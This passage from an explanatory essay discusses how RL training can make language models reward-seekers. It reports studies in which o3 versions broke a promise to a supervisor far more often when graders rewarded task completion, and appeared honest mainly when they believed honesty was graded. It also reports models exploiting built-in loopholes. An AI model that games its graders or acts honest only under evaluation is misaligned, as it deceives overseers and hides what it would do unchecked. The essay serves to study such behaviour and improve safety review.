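It seems likely that short training runs mostly make the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find, and that longer runs can add new abilities, because skills learned on solvable problems help the model solve new ones. Repeated rounds of training blur this distinction. A solution that took 1,000 samples to find in one round may take ten in the next, and the model can then build on it to find something that sampling from the original model would never have found in practice. Training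 can make unwanted behaviour more common in the same way. A trick that the base model tries once in 10,000 answers is hardly a threat, but if training makes it routine, that change matters whether or not the trick counts as a new ability.

### Learning what the grader wants

Training on selected outputs strengthens whatever made them score well, including any tendency to work out how outputs are scored. In best-of-N with frozen weights, over-optimisation happens in the selection step, but a model trained on the selected outputs may itself have learned to predict what evaluators reward.

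Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward-hacking means taking high-scoring actions that the designers didn't intend. A simple game-playing agent that drives a boat in circles to collect points does this with no concept of a reward. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will score highly and acting on it. A model that considers faking its test results, but decides against it because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without reward-hacking. It behaves exactly as the developer wanted, so ordinary tests won't reveal the reward-seeking.

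Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell such a model from one that shares its developer's aims. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain programming style while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two. If $f$ is the style, the measure is

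$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader likes } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader dislikes } f)$$

A model that follows its users or developers will have a negative gap, and one that ignores all of them will have a gap near zero. Training the belief into the model has an advantage over stating it in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise a prompted belief as a test and answer accordingly. To check the method, the team trained models to flatter one authority. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

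*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applies the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour rose over the run, while gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied among the evaluations.

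The most worrying result concerns honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, grader said to reward finishing the task | Broke its promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version looks very honest if it believes graders reward honesty. Without the contrast, an evaluator could easily have mistaken the 9% for evidence of good character.

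It is unclear how general this effect is. The figures come from intermediate versions of o3 that OpenAI had not yet trained for safety, so they don't describe the released model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, but did not find it. Meinke, a co-author of the o3 study, nevertheless writes that current models are "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. The Olmo result is a reason to doubt that RLVR by itself produces this behavior. The amount and variety of the training may matter.

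There is a theoretical reason to suspect that varied training environments encourage reward-seeking. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts. If they cover ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets about 1,000 chances to earn reward. If they cover 1,000 environments, it gets about ten. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all 10,000 attempts in both cases. *Physics of RL* builds a mathematical toy model of this competition, in which enough diversity lets reward-seeking win even if it starts out very rare. If real training works the same way, developers face a problem, because variety is also the usual remedy for a model that has learned something too narrow. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) develops a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more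 common, and checks it on real training runs. Such measurements could help test whether variety has this effect.

Plain reward hacking is less predictable than this might suggest. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put models in four kinds of environment with built-in loopholes, and the models often learned to exploit them without being told to. But EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that getting models to cheat through reinforcement learning was harder than expected. The team suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize cheating from one coding problem to another. In separate experiments that trained models directly on examples, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily. Højmark and colleagues also saw the largest effect of training to cheat in GPT-OSS, where the average gap rose from 33 points to 86.

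### Can the core and the search be kept apart?

The scaffold is still a separate program, and a developer can still change which answers it selects by changing its evaluator. But the model inside most current loops isn't a heuristic core in the strict sense. It searches within each call, and part of what it searches for may come from graders used in its training that are unknown to the loop's user. Changing the loop's test suite doesn't change that influence.

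Training also changes the baseline for the N-fold cap, which still holds but is now relative to the trained model. In the idealised cycle above, three rounds of best-of-4 can make an output up to 64 times as likely in a single call. A user who then runs the trained model in a best-of-64 loop can make that output up to 64 times as likely again, or up to 4,096 times as likely as in a single call to the original model.

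A developer who wanted to keep the two apart would have to freeze the model after training it only to predict text, keep the loop's results and scores out of later training, and do the exploring in code that people can read. Karan and Du's results suggest that this need not sacrifice much accuracy on school maths. A bigger obstacle is the computation needed to search every time a question is asked. One rStar-Math round with 16 solutions for each of 747,000 problems takes about 12 million solutions. If the training then lets a service answer with one solution instead of eight, it saves seven per question and makes up the 12 million after about 1.7 million questions, fewer than a popular assistant answers in a day. This ignores the computation used for the training itself. The trained model alone would be less accurate than the full search, but many users would accept that for a quick reply.

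A strict split is even harder to maintain on long tasks. The model that led Anthropic's 1,000 agents divided up the work itself, and a plain text predictor with a hand-written planner probably could not have done the same.

An obvious compromise is to train the results of search into the model only where an exact checker supplies the reward. This removes the errors of a learned grader, but not the problem that Højmark and colleagues describe. A model whose goal is to solve the task and a model whose goal is to satisfy the checker get the same reward from a perfect checker, so training can't distinguish them, even though they may later behave differently on work that nobody checks.

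Strict separation therefore looks workable for specialised tools with a reliable checker and users who can pay for many samples. Developers of general assistants have largely given it up. A safety review of their systems is incomplete if it covers only the scaffold's code and the current evaluator. Reviewers also need contrastive tests on versions of the model saved during training and a record of the graders used to train it.
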